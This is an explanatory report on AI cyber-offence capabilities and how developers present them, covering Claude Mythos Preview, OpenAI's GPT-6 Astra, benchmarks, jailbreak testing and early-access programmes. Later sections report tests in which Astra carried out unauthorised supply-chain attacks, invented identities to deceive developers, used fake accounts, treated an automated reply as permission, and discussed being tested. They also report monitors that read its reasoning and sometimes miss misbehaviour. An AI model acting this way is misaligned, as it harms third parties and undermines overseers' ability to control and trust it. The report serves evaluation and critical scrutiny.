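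Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the improvement was probably more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. A model that can write an exploit can also use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people time. Anthropic's later figures showed that its ratings of critical flaws still needed a lot of correction, so the improvement is only relative to earlier models.

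### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman criticized how Anthropic presented Mythos on the Core Memory podcast in April. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify this. He compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell selected customers a shelter for $100 million.

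Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had an obvious interest in making Mythos look less special and Anthropic's restrictions less principled. OpenAI had also used public warnings, from GPT-2 in 2019 to its repeated forecasts of High capability. AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reported that about a week later Altman announced OpenAI would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, first to "critical cyber defenders". OpenAI asked applicants for their credentials and planned use. This made Altman look inconsistent, but it does not prove him wrong about Anthropic's motives. He also admitted in the same interview that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

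The bomb shelter comparison is partly backwards, because the only $100 million figure in Anthropic's announcement was the maximum value of credits it would give to partners and others working on defence. Free credits can still be a good way to win customers, and Altman's complaint that Anthropic alone chose the partners was accurate.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, had less at stake commercially, although he writes for readers who want help resisting excitement about technology. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he objected mainly that the press had taken Anthropic at its word. He pointed out that models had been able to exploit known flaws since 2024, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. He considered Mythos's gain of about 16 points over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym solid progress, not a "nightmarish leap".

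Newport was right that the ability was not new, and a later correction supports him. Epoch AI now puts Opus 4.6 at 74% on CyberGym, which narrows the gap with Mythos to about nine points. But CyberGym left Mythos little room to show a large improvement, and it mostly tests whether a model can make a program crash, which is far short of taking control of it. Newport also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with Mythos's lead on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers published after Anthropic announced the model.

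His article shows that doubts can spread as carelessly as claims, because it cited remarks by the head of Hugging Face and the experiment by Fort as two separate findings. A reader pointed out below the article that they were the same experiment. About a week after UK AISI had published its first test, Neowin similarly wrote that nobody could independently verify Anthropic's claims.

Marcus had made a similar case in April in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*. He cited the missing protections in the Firefox test, the results from small models, and what he saw as merely incremental progress. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played", he wrote. He has argued for years that people overrate language models, so the conclusion suited him. Still, he accepted that the demonstration proved the need for better regulation and technical preparation,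 which is much the same practical advice Anthropic gave.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it gave up revenue by withholding its best model, which would be good evidence of sincerity if it could otherwise have sold the model widely. But the leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, Anthropic gave up less revenue than it seemed to. Cyber risk and limited computing power could both have been genuine reasons for the delay, and outsiders can't tell which would have been enough by itself.

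The outside tests and the hundreds of fixes are better evidence against the charge of marketing. UK AISI and Epoch AI both found that the model was a real advance, and a maintainer who changes the code has usually accepted that something was wrong with it. But a fix doesn't prove that the flaw was dangerous or that a cheaper model would have missed it.

GPT-5.5 closely matched only the early version of Mythos Preview, which weakens some sceptics' argument that the two models were about equally capable. The sceptics also argued that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe, but a few quiet weeks cannot rule out attacks that nobody has noticed or that take longer to prepare.

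### How to separate a warning from a promotion

Altman's charge is about Anthropic's motives and wording, and it doesn't settle whether the model can do what Anthropic said. Anthropic could have a commercial motive for its warning and still be right about the model. But the warning is weaker evidence if Anthropic would have issued it whether or not it was true.

A developer's vague warning is weaker evidence of danger than a specific claim that outsiders can check. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model is as dangerous as its developer might claim. The developer would issue a vague warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings also attract customers. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 27%. Now suppose the developer instead makes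 a specific claim that outsiders could soon show to be false. It has the same commercial motive but more to lose by exaggerating, so it would make the claim 90% of the time if the danger were real and only 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing this claim multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to about 69%.

Anthropic's Firefox comparison with Opus 4.6 was more specific than the phrase "step change" because it had a stated baseline. Even with that baseline, Anthropic led with the most flattering measure and left the test conditions to a footnote, so readers need more than one comparison. Critics were right to complain about this presentation, even though the improvement was real.

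Reported failures count against the charge of marketing because an advertiser has little reason to mention them. Anthropic's researchers reported several, but they did not report how often the model wrongly flagged safe code as vulnerable. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier praised Anthropic's restraint, which he said was in many ways the responsible disclosure that security researchers had asked for, but he complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic could have published the false-alarm rate without revealing any unfixed flaws.

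Independent access lets someone other than the developer choose the test. UK AISI had such access and reported a failure as well as a success. The partners also had access, but Anthropic set the terms and paid for it. The sceptics at AISLE and Vidoc had none, so they tested other models and argued about what the results implied for Mythos. Anthropic had good reason not to give every sceptic a model without safeguards, but it could have let one or two of them run a fixed test under supervision, on software whose flaws maintainers had already repaired.

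Finally, the developer should make claims that could be proved wrong. Outside reviewers can check Anthropic's estimate of more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities by counting how many they confirm. Anthropic also forecast a "wave" of models that outpace defenders, but it gave no date and no way of telling who is ahead, so the forecast cannot be tested. Altman's accusation has the same problem, because he did not say which of Anthropic's results he thought were exaggerated or what evidence would change his mind.

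## OpenAI's three statements on Astra, August to September 2026

In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, its own unreleased model. On 1 September, it said that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and a much longer account, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's claims about one model at three points within 27 days.

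| | 7 August | 1 September | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal tests from "the past few days" and expert assessments, without scores | A public benchmark, 20 newer flaws, and attacks on a browser and an operating system | The same tests in more detail, further benchmarks, and results from outside testers |
| Certainty | "Cannot rule out" Critical, on preliminary results | "We now believe Astra meets" Critical | Astra "meets our Critical threshold" |
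| Safeguards | Stricter controls inside the company; a pause in work that did not meet them | Stronger refusals and monitoring, which OpenAI judged sufficient for release | The same judgement, with test results and some known weaknesses |
| Access | No release plan; tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations to follow | Release "soon", with advanced cyber work limited to a small group of testers | Broad release, with advanced cyber work still restricted |

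### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

On 7 August, OpenAI did not have good evidence either that Astra met the threshold or that it fell short. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from test results it called preliminary.

A developer can end up in this position because the model is strong or because the tests are weak. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.3-Codex partly by capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, but it retired both before the Astra assessment because models were scoring too close to the maximum. A perfect score on an easy test can't rule out greater ability. In August, OpenAI gave no scores or test names, so readers could not tell how much of its doubt came from Astra's strength and how much from the tests' weakness.

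The phrase also leaves open how likely the developer thinks the danger is. It can still be reasonable to act on it, because acting too late may cost far more than acting needlessly. Suppose stricter controls and a pause cost the developer 1 unit, and developing a Critical model without them would cause an average loss of 50 units. If p is the probability that the model is Critical, the precautions are worth their cost when

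p × 50 > 1, or p > 2%.

The same developer might want to be 90% sure before announcing that the model had reached the threshold, so "cannot rule out" would cover every probability from 2% to 90%. A security manager would want to know whether OpenAI meant 5% or 80%, but OpenAI had the same reason to tighten its controls either way.

A developer that uses the phrase by itself commits only to not calling the model safe by this measure. The phrase is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, since it would have remained true even if Astra had later turned out to be well below Critical. OpenAI made it more useful by naming the model, which it had not done in its December 2025 warning, and by reaching a conclusion 25 days later. OpenAI was less clear about GPT-5.3-Codex, which in September 2026 it still described only as the first model it had "treated as" High.

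OpenAI's more concrete commitments were the actions it announced on 7 August:

- It introduced stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky actions.
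- It increased its testing of the safeguards that a release would need.
- It promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

Most of these steps apply inside the company, as they should at this level. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and it did not say how much work that was.

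Defenders learned little from the August post, which gave no release date and named no type of software at particular risk. OpenAI also told Axios that it was slowing the release (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*), but did not say so in the post. In September, a spokesperson said the delay was due to a general pause after the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, and to extra safety work on Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the length of the delay as "a certain number of weeks".

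### A perfect score and a newer test

On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. The model receives the faulty source code, the fix and a short description of the flaw, but no example of an attack. It has five attempts at each flaw and gets full marks if it can run code of its choice in any attempt.

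This scoring is generous, so Astra's 100% doesn't show that it succeeds on every attempt. If a model had a 56% chance of success on each attempt, and attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 98.4% of flaws. Its chance of a perfect score on all 41 would be about 50% (0.984^41). Astra may be much more reliable than that, since it got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

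OpenAI also suspected contamination and gave an example in the system card. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, which dates from 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control of the program. Because the result depended on Astra's recall of published flaws, it is a poor guide to how the model would do with new ones, even though the second flaw would serve a real attacker just as well.

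OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text to do so. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because the model could not have memorised exploits for these flaws. However, OpenAI chose the flaws and ran the test itself. Forlini's article mixes up the two tests by describing ExploitBench as a benchmark that OpenAI built from 20 flaws.

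Astra did less well on ExploitGym, which has stricter rules. It solved 42.4% of the tasks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A model gets credit on ExploitGym only if it completes the attack and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw, so Astra's substitution of one flaw for another would have scored nothing.

OpenAI noted on 1 September that its benchmark results reflected Daybreak Blue access, which it gives to vetted defenders, rather than the ordinary product. On tasks that required a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 92% with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it. Customers with an ordinary subscription should therefore not expect to be able to write browser exploits, despite Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, but someone who stole the model's weights could expect to.

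### Attacks on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI's case for Critical depends most on its expert-led assessments, in which Astra attacked widely used, hardened software. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional copies of the model working in parallel). They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but they could not suggest ideas or tell it where to look. Security researchers who use AI usually give it both kinds of help, so this was a stricter test of whether the model could work alone.

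After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public browser's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI had described the target only as a "hardened browser", and it disclosed the missing protections only in the system card. The second attack makes the result more convincing because it succeeded against the browser people actually use. In April, Carlini and colleagues had run Anthropic's Firefox test without the sandbox.

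Astra needed less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in the operating system and turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. Anthropic had published hash commitments for its findings in April, but OpenAI published none with these results, so readers will find it harder to connect a later fix to OpenAI's claim.

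### Whether Astra fits the definition

The first part of OpenAI's definition of Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described in detail successes against only two, a browser and an operating system, though both are very widely used and a model that can break into them could probably break into others. When OpenAI explained the result to the public, it used wording that is easier to satisfy than the framework's definition, writing that "with the right tools and access" Astra could exploit flaws across many "well-protected systems". At a press briefing, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, gave Axios and other reporters nearly the same sentence, but the part that Axios quoted omits the condition about tools and access.

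Irregular, the outside firm that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, found a large improvement but did not confirm the claim about hardened systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported the same limit in the system card.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
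|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, run by OpenAI | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench, run by OpenAI | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Reach attack goals on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, hardest level | The same | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
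| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out long attacks in several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion, run by Irregular | Get past security defenses | 51% | 52% |

OpenAI's models have become much better at long attacks since February. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, while Astra solved nine of ten at least once. But GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges, so OpenAI's models appear to have made no progress at evasion in seven months, assuming the challenges are comparable. Attackers need to evade detection to stay inside a well-monitored company.

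Irregular's findings do not refute OpenAI's. In OpenAI's test, Astra spent 41 hours on the browser with many subagents, and Irregular may have given it less time or used a stricter definition of "fully hardened". Astra took control of the affected process on Irregular's own browser target, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. So at release, the only evidence that Astra could defeat a fully protected browser came from OpenAI. If OpenAI interpreted its definition loosely, it did so in the cautious direction, since calling Astra High would have required fewer safeguards. But the higher label may also have attracted customers, because OpenAI sells its models for defensive security.

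Better outside evidence came three months after the release. It concerned the other way to reach Critical, which is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the models were told only to take over the research department's administrator account and had to devise their own techniques. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes out of 11 suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 76% under the same conditions.

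Those conditions helped the models. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and nobody was watching for intruders. Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, which would have given an alert security team plenty of time to respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The same article says the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but the Mythos Preview results it cites come from an easier network and aren't directly comparable.

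UK AISI's result makes OpenAI's September finding more credible but doesn't fully confirm it. Astra devised new attacks on a hardened network from a broad goal, but because of the router mistake, it did not have to carry out the whole attack from outside. The models also ran without their safeguards. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the product had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those protections are relevant to what customers can do with the model, but they don't weaken the evidence of its capabilities.

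### What happens to the other 8.5%

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. Forlini pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests. That figure applies only to the test and does not measure how many criminals would get help from the product.

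The requests were unusually hard to refuse because other AI models had written them specifically to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. The 8.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra fails in ordinary use. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also favours Astra, since the requests targeted earlier models. To try to make sure that Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

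The test also covered only the model's own refusals. In the product, separate classifiers can block an answer after the model has agreed to give it, and OpenAI can suspend the account. But an attacker can try more than once. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, eight requests would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, because Astra may refuse every version of a very dangerous request, but the calculation shows why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone.

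The more relevant tests included all the safeguards. Four private firms, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In February, by contrast, hired testers had found six universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's automated search found new ways to get Astra to help with exploits, and the company then added defenses against them. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them hard to find.

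### How OpenAI could release a Critical model

The version of OpenAI's framework in force since April 2025 requires safeguards and security controls for models at the Critical level, but doesn't ban their public release. In December 2025, however, Axios had described Critical as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly", and a reader who remembered this might have concluded in September that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

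Axios's description is closer to the framework's first version, from December 2023. That version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Even under those rules, a dangerous ability would not have prevented a release if OpenAI had judged that the safeguards lowered the risk enough.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not redefine the Critical threshold to allow the release. Although OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, the two conditions for Critical in its August post, its September post and the system card are in substance the same as in April 2025.

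This standard is much harder to check than the threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders made the decision, using a safeguards report that OpenAI published only in summary. OpenAI had considered three kinds of disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. In the system card, OpenAI does not state how likely it thinks each of these is with and without the safeguards, or how low the risk had to be. OpenAI could have published the standard it applied, though it had some reason to withhold details that could help attackers.

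OpenAI also added a monitor to guard against harmful actions that no user had requested. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop a task, but OpenAI warned that it may miss misbehaviour or react too late. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing.

### Two tests of attacks that nobody requested

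On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to act as its developer intends. Its main evidence included a test inspired by the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI added a honeypot to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, a vulnerable part of the surrounding system that contained the answer but that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in about 55% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

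On 28 September, UK AISI published test results that ranked the two models the other way round. The test covered supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. UK AISI gave each model a difficult security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real project was at risk. Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

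| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK AISI's supply chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Planted services next to the assigned task | Simulated open-source projects on the internet |
| What counted | An attack on the planted services | A completed supply chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 55% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both organisations tested the models without the usual cyber safeguards, so neither result describes the public product. The results are compatible, because a model can learn to leave nearby test systems alone without applying the same restraint to strangers' software on the internet. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this honeypot, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and some of those tasks may have been more like the honeypot than like a supply chain attack.

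Greater ability may explain part of UK AISI's result, because a supply chain attack takes many steps and a less capable model might start one and fail to finish it. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% therefore does not show that Astra was nearly five times as willing to attack. Astra was more careful in one respect, often asking for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

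Clearer instructions made such attacks much rarer. In the results that UK AISI supplied for the system card, Astra carried them out in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% figure is well below the 29.2% published later in the month, but UK AISI may have changed the test or counted attacks differently, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend. Even at a rate of two in 500, Astra could carry out many attacks if customers gave it enough similar tasks.

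The main doubt about UK AISI's test is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes interpreted the clues correctly. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nobody could be harmed, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had mistaken real systems for simulated ones before attacking them. It concluded that Astra might also attempt an attack outside a simulation.

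The same doubt applies to results that make Astra look good. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort, so it considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence either way. OpenAI's broadest comparison is less affected by this problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned being tested. This supports a claim that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary office work, when it has not been given an almost impossible hacking task.

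OpenAI included UK AISI's findings in the system card but not in the *Safety overview*, where it wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Anyone who read only the overview would have missed the most important outside evidence against that claim. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

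## Early access: who may use a model first, and what they may say

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, and OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities in September, but both companies gave selected outsiders access. For months, those outsiders may be the only people besides the developer's staff who know what such a model is like to work with. Their accounts are useful, but how useful depends on who chose them, who paid and what they were free to publish.

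### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it listed 12 members: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave a lower total of around 40 organisations, including the 12 members. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so some may have been the "early access customers" that Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned in March.

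Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits. After using these, they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it set the price. It also gave open-source security organisations $4 million in cash, which can be used to pay people to repair flaws. The credits mostly help to find more flaws, and maintainers were soon asking Anthropic to slow down its reports.

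Anthropic ran a separate scheme that gave vetted security teams its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. On 6 October it merged the two schemes into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation applies once, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access later. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, but that tier includes Mythos models, which in April were open only to selected organisations.

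Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. A company that uses the model to search its own code therefore trusts Anthropic with a record of that code's weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage that they control.

*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, states that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and much of their code is presumably private, so outsiders cannot check the total. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that estimate extrapolates from partners who may have been unusually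 active.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its trusted access programme in February 2026, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* describes the programme's three levels of access as of May: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group doing specialised work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. Only about 30 partners could use it, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial.

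Defenders complained that models refused too much of their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, but the model can still refuse. Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and to refuse less often.

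OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the level of access matters for advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access answered 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol available through Red, answered 95.0%. These figures measure how often a model attempts the work, not whether the attack succeeds.

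| Tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident response and analysis of malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | The same, plus authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group of organisations, including existing Glasswing members | Tests of power grids, flight systems and other safety-critical systems, with the fewest restrictions |
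| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, investigating incidents and checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations; at first only some of them for the newest model | Advanced vulnerability research, exploits and authorised attacks |

Google's Fairwind Program similarly offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). In March, Anthropic's spokesperson called the company's limited testing "standard practice across the industry", which had become a fair description for cyber models by November.

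### Customers, defenders and testers

"Early access" can mean a customer trying a product, a defender using it to repair their own systems, or an independent tester measuring what it can do.

| | Customer | Defender | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The developer | The developer, together with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | The developer usually picks private firms; government bodies test under agreements with it |
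| Who pays? | The customer, unless the developer offers a free trial | Often the developer at first, through credits | Taxpayers fund government bodies; private firms may work for the developer |
| What may they publish? | What their contract allows, while the developer picks the quotations for its launch page | Flaws in their own software, usually after a fix | Their own findings, without details that would help attackers |
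| What is their praise worth? | Little, unless they describe a fair comparison | A good deal on whether a flaw was real, less on whether another model would have missed it | The most, if they chose the test and report failures too |

Customer praise is weak evidence mainly because the developer selects it. Suppose 30 companies try a model and nine like it. The developer can quote the three most enthusiastic, and its launch page will look the same as if all 30 had liked it. Confidentiality rules can make this worse. Reclaim Security, a member of Anthropic's earlier verification programme, says the programme ran under confidentiality requirements, so we can't assume that members who say nothing are satisfied.

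OpenAI's August post, for example, quoted the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had done some work in less than a day that older models had failed to do in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He may well be right, but he did not say what the work was or how hard his staff had tried to do it with the older models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) listed SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, among the other partners that praised the model.

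In OpenAI's own results in the same post, however, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary Sol model at finding flaws and writing reports on them. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench. The Next Web concluded that the specialist model was better at a narrow offensive task but not at every related task. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but it had not yet published a system card for the model.

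Some companies use their membership as advertising. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported Anthropic's acceptance of the security company ArmorCode as news. Escape, which sells automated security testing, announced its own acceptance. Acceptance shows that Anthropic approved a company's identity and purpose, but it does not show whether the company's product works.

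Defenders know their own software better than the AI developer does, so when Mozilla rates a Firefox flaw as serious and fixes it, its judgement is hard to dismiss. But Mozilla can't tell how well another model would have done unless it gives both models the same code and budget.

Independent testers can make that comparison. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra but published its own account, including the finding that Astra failed against fully hardened targets. A private tester may still hope for more work from the developer, so its findings are especially convincing when the developer would rather not advertise them.

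### What outsiders could confirm about GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. It had published a study the day before in which an unnamed "upcoming" model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* said the study read like "guerilla marketing" but that nobody should ignore the results.

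The study's method is fairly clear from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026):

1. One group of AI agents selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security.
2. A second group searched it and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or about 75%.
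4. Further agents wrote 1,169 exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, with the standard protections switched on.
5. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 flaws.

The run cost $1.2 million in credits, or about $1,280 per flaw. An attacker would already need access to the machine, so none of these exploits could be used to break in from the internet.

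In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Those 20 attacks worked, but they did not prove that the assigned flaws were exploitable. Astra had made the same kind of substitution on ExploitBench. After the human review, OpenAI added an independent check, and its researchers review every exploit and repair before sending it to the Linux maintainers.

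CNA reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, maintainers had repaired 61, and 299 others were under public discussion. Subtracting both from 948 leaves 588, so OpenAI probably counted a flaw as unknown if nobody had repaired it or reported it publicly by then. On that reading, other people had independently found 360 of the flaws (38%), which is good evidence that the system finds real flaws.

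The Firefox result has better outside support. OpenAI found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, who called the model "world-class" and said it had found the flaws even after several generations of AI models had helped harden the browser. The fixes support his account of the flaws, but they don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is better than the earlier models, which might have found some of the same flaws in a longer search.

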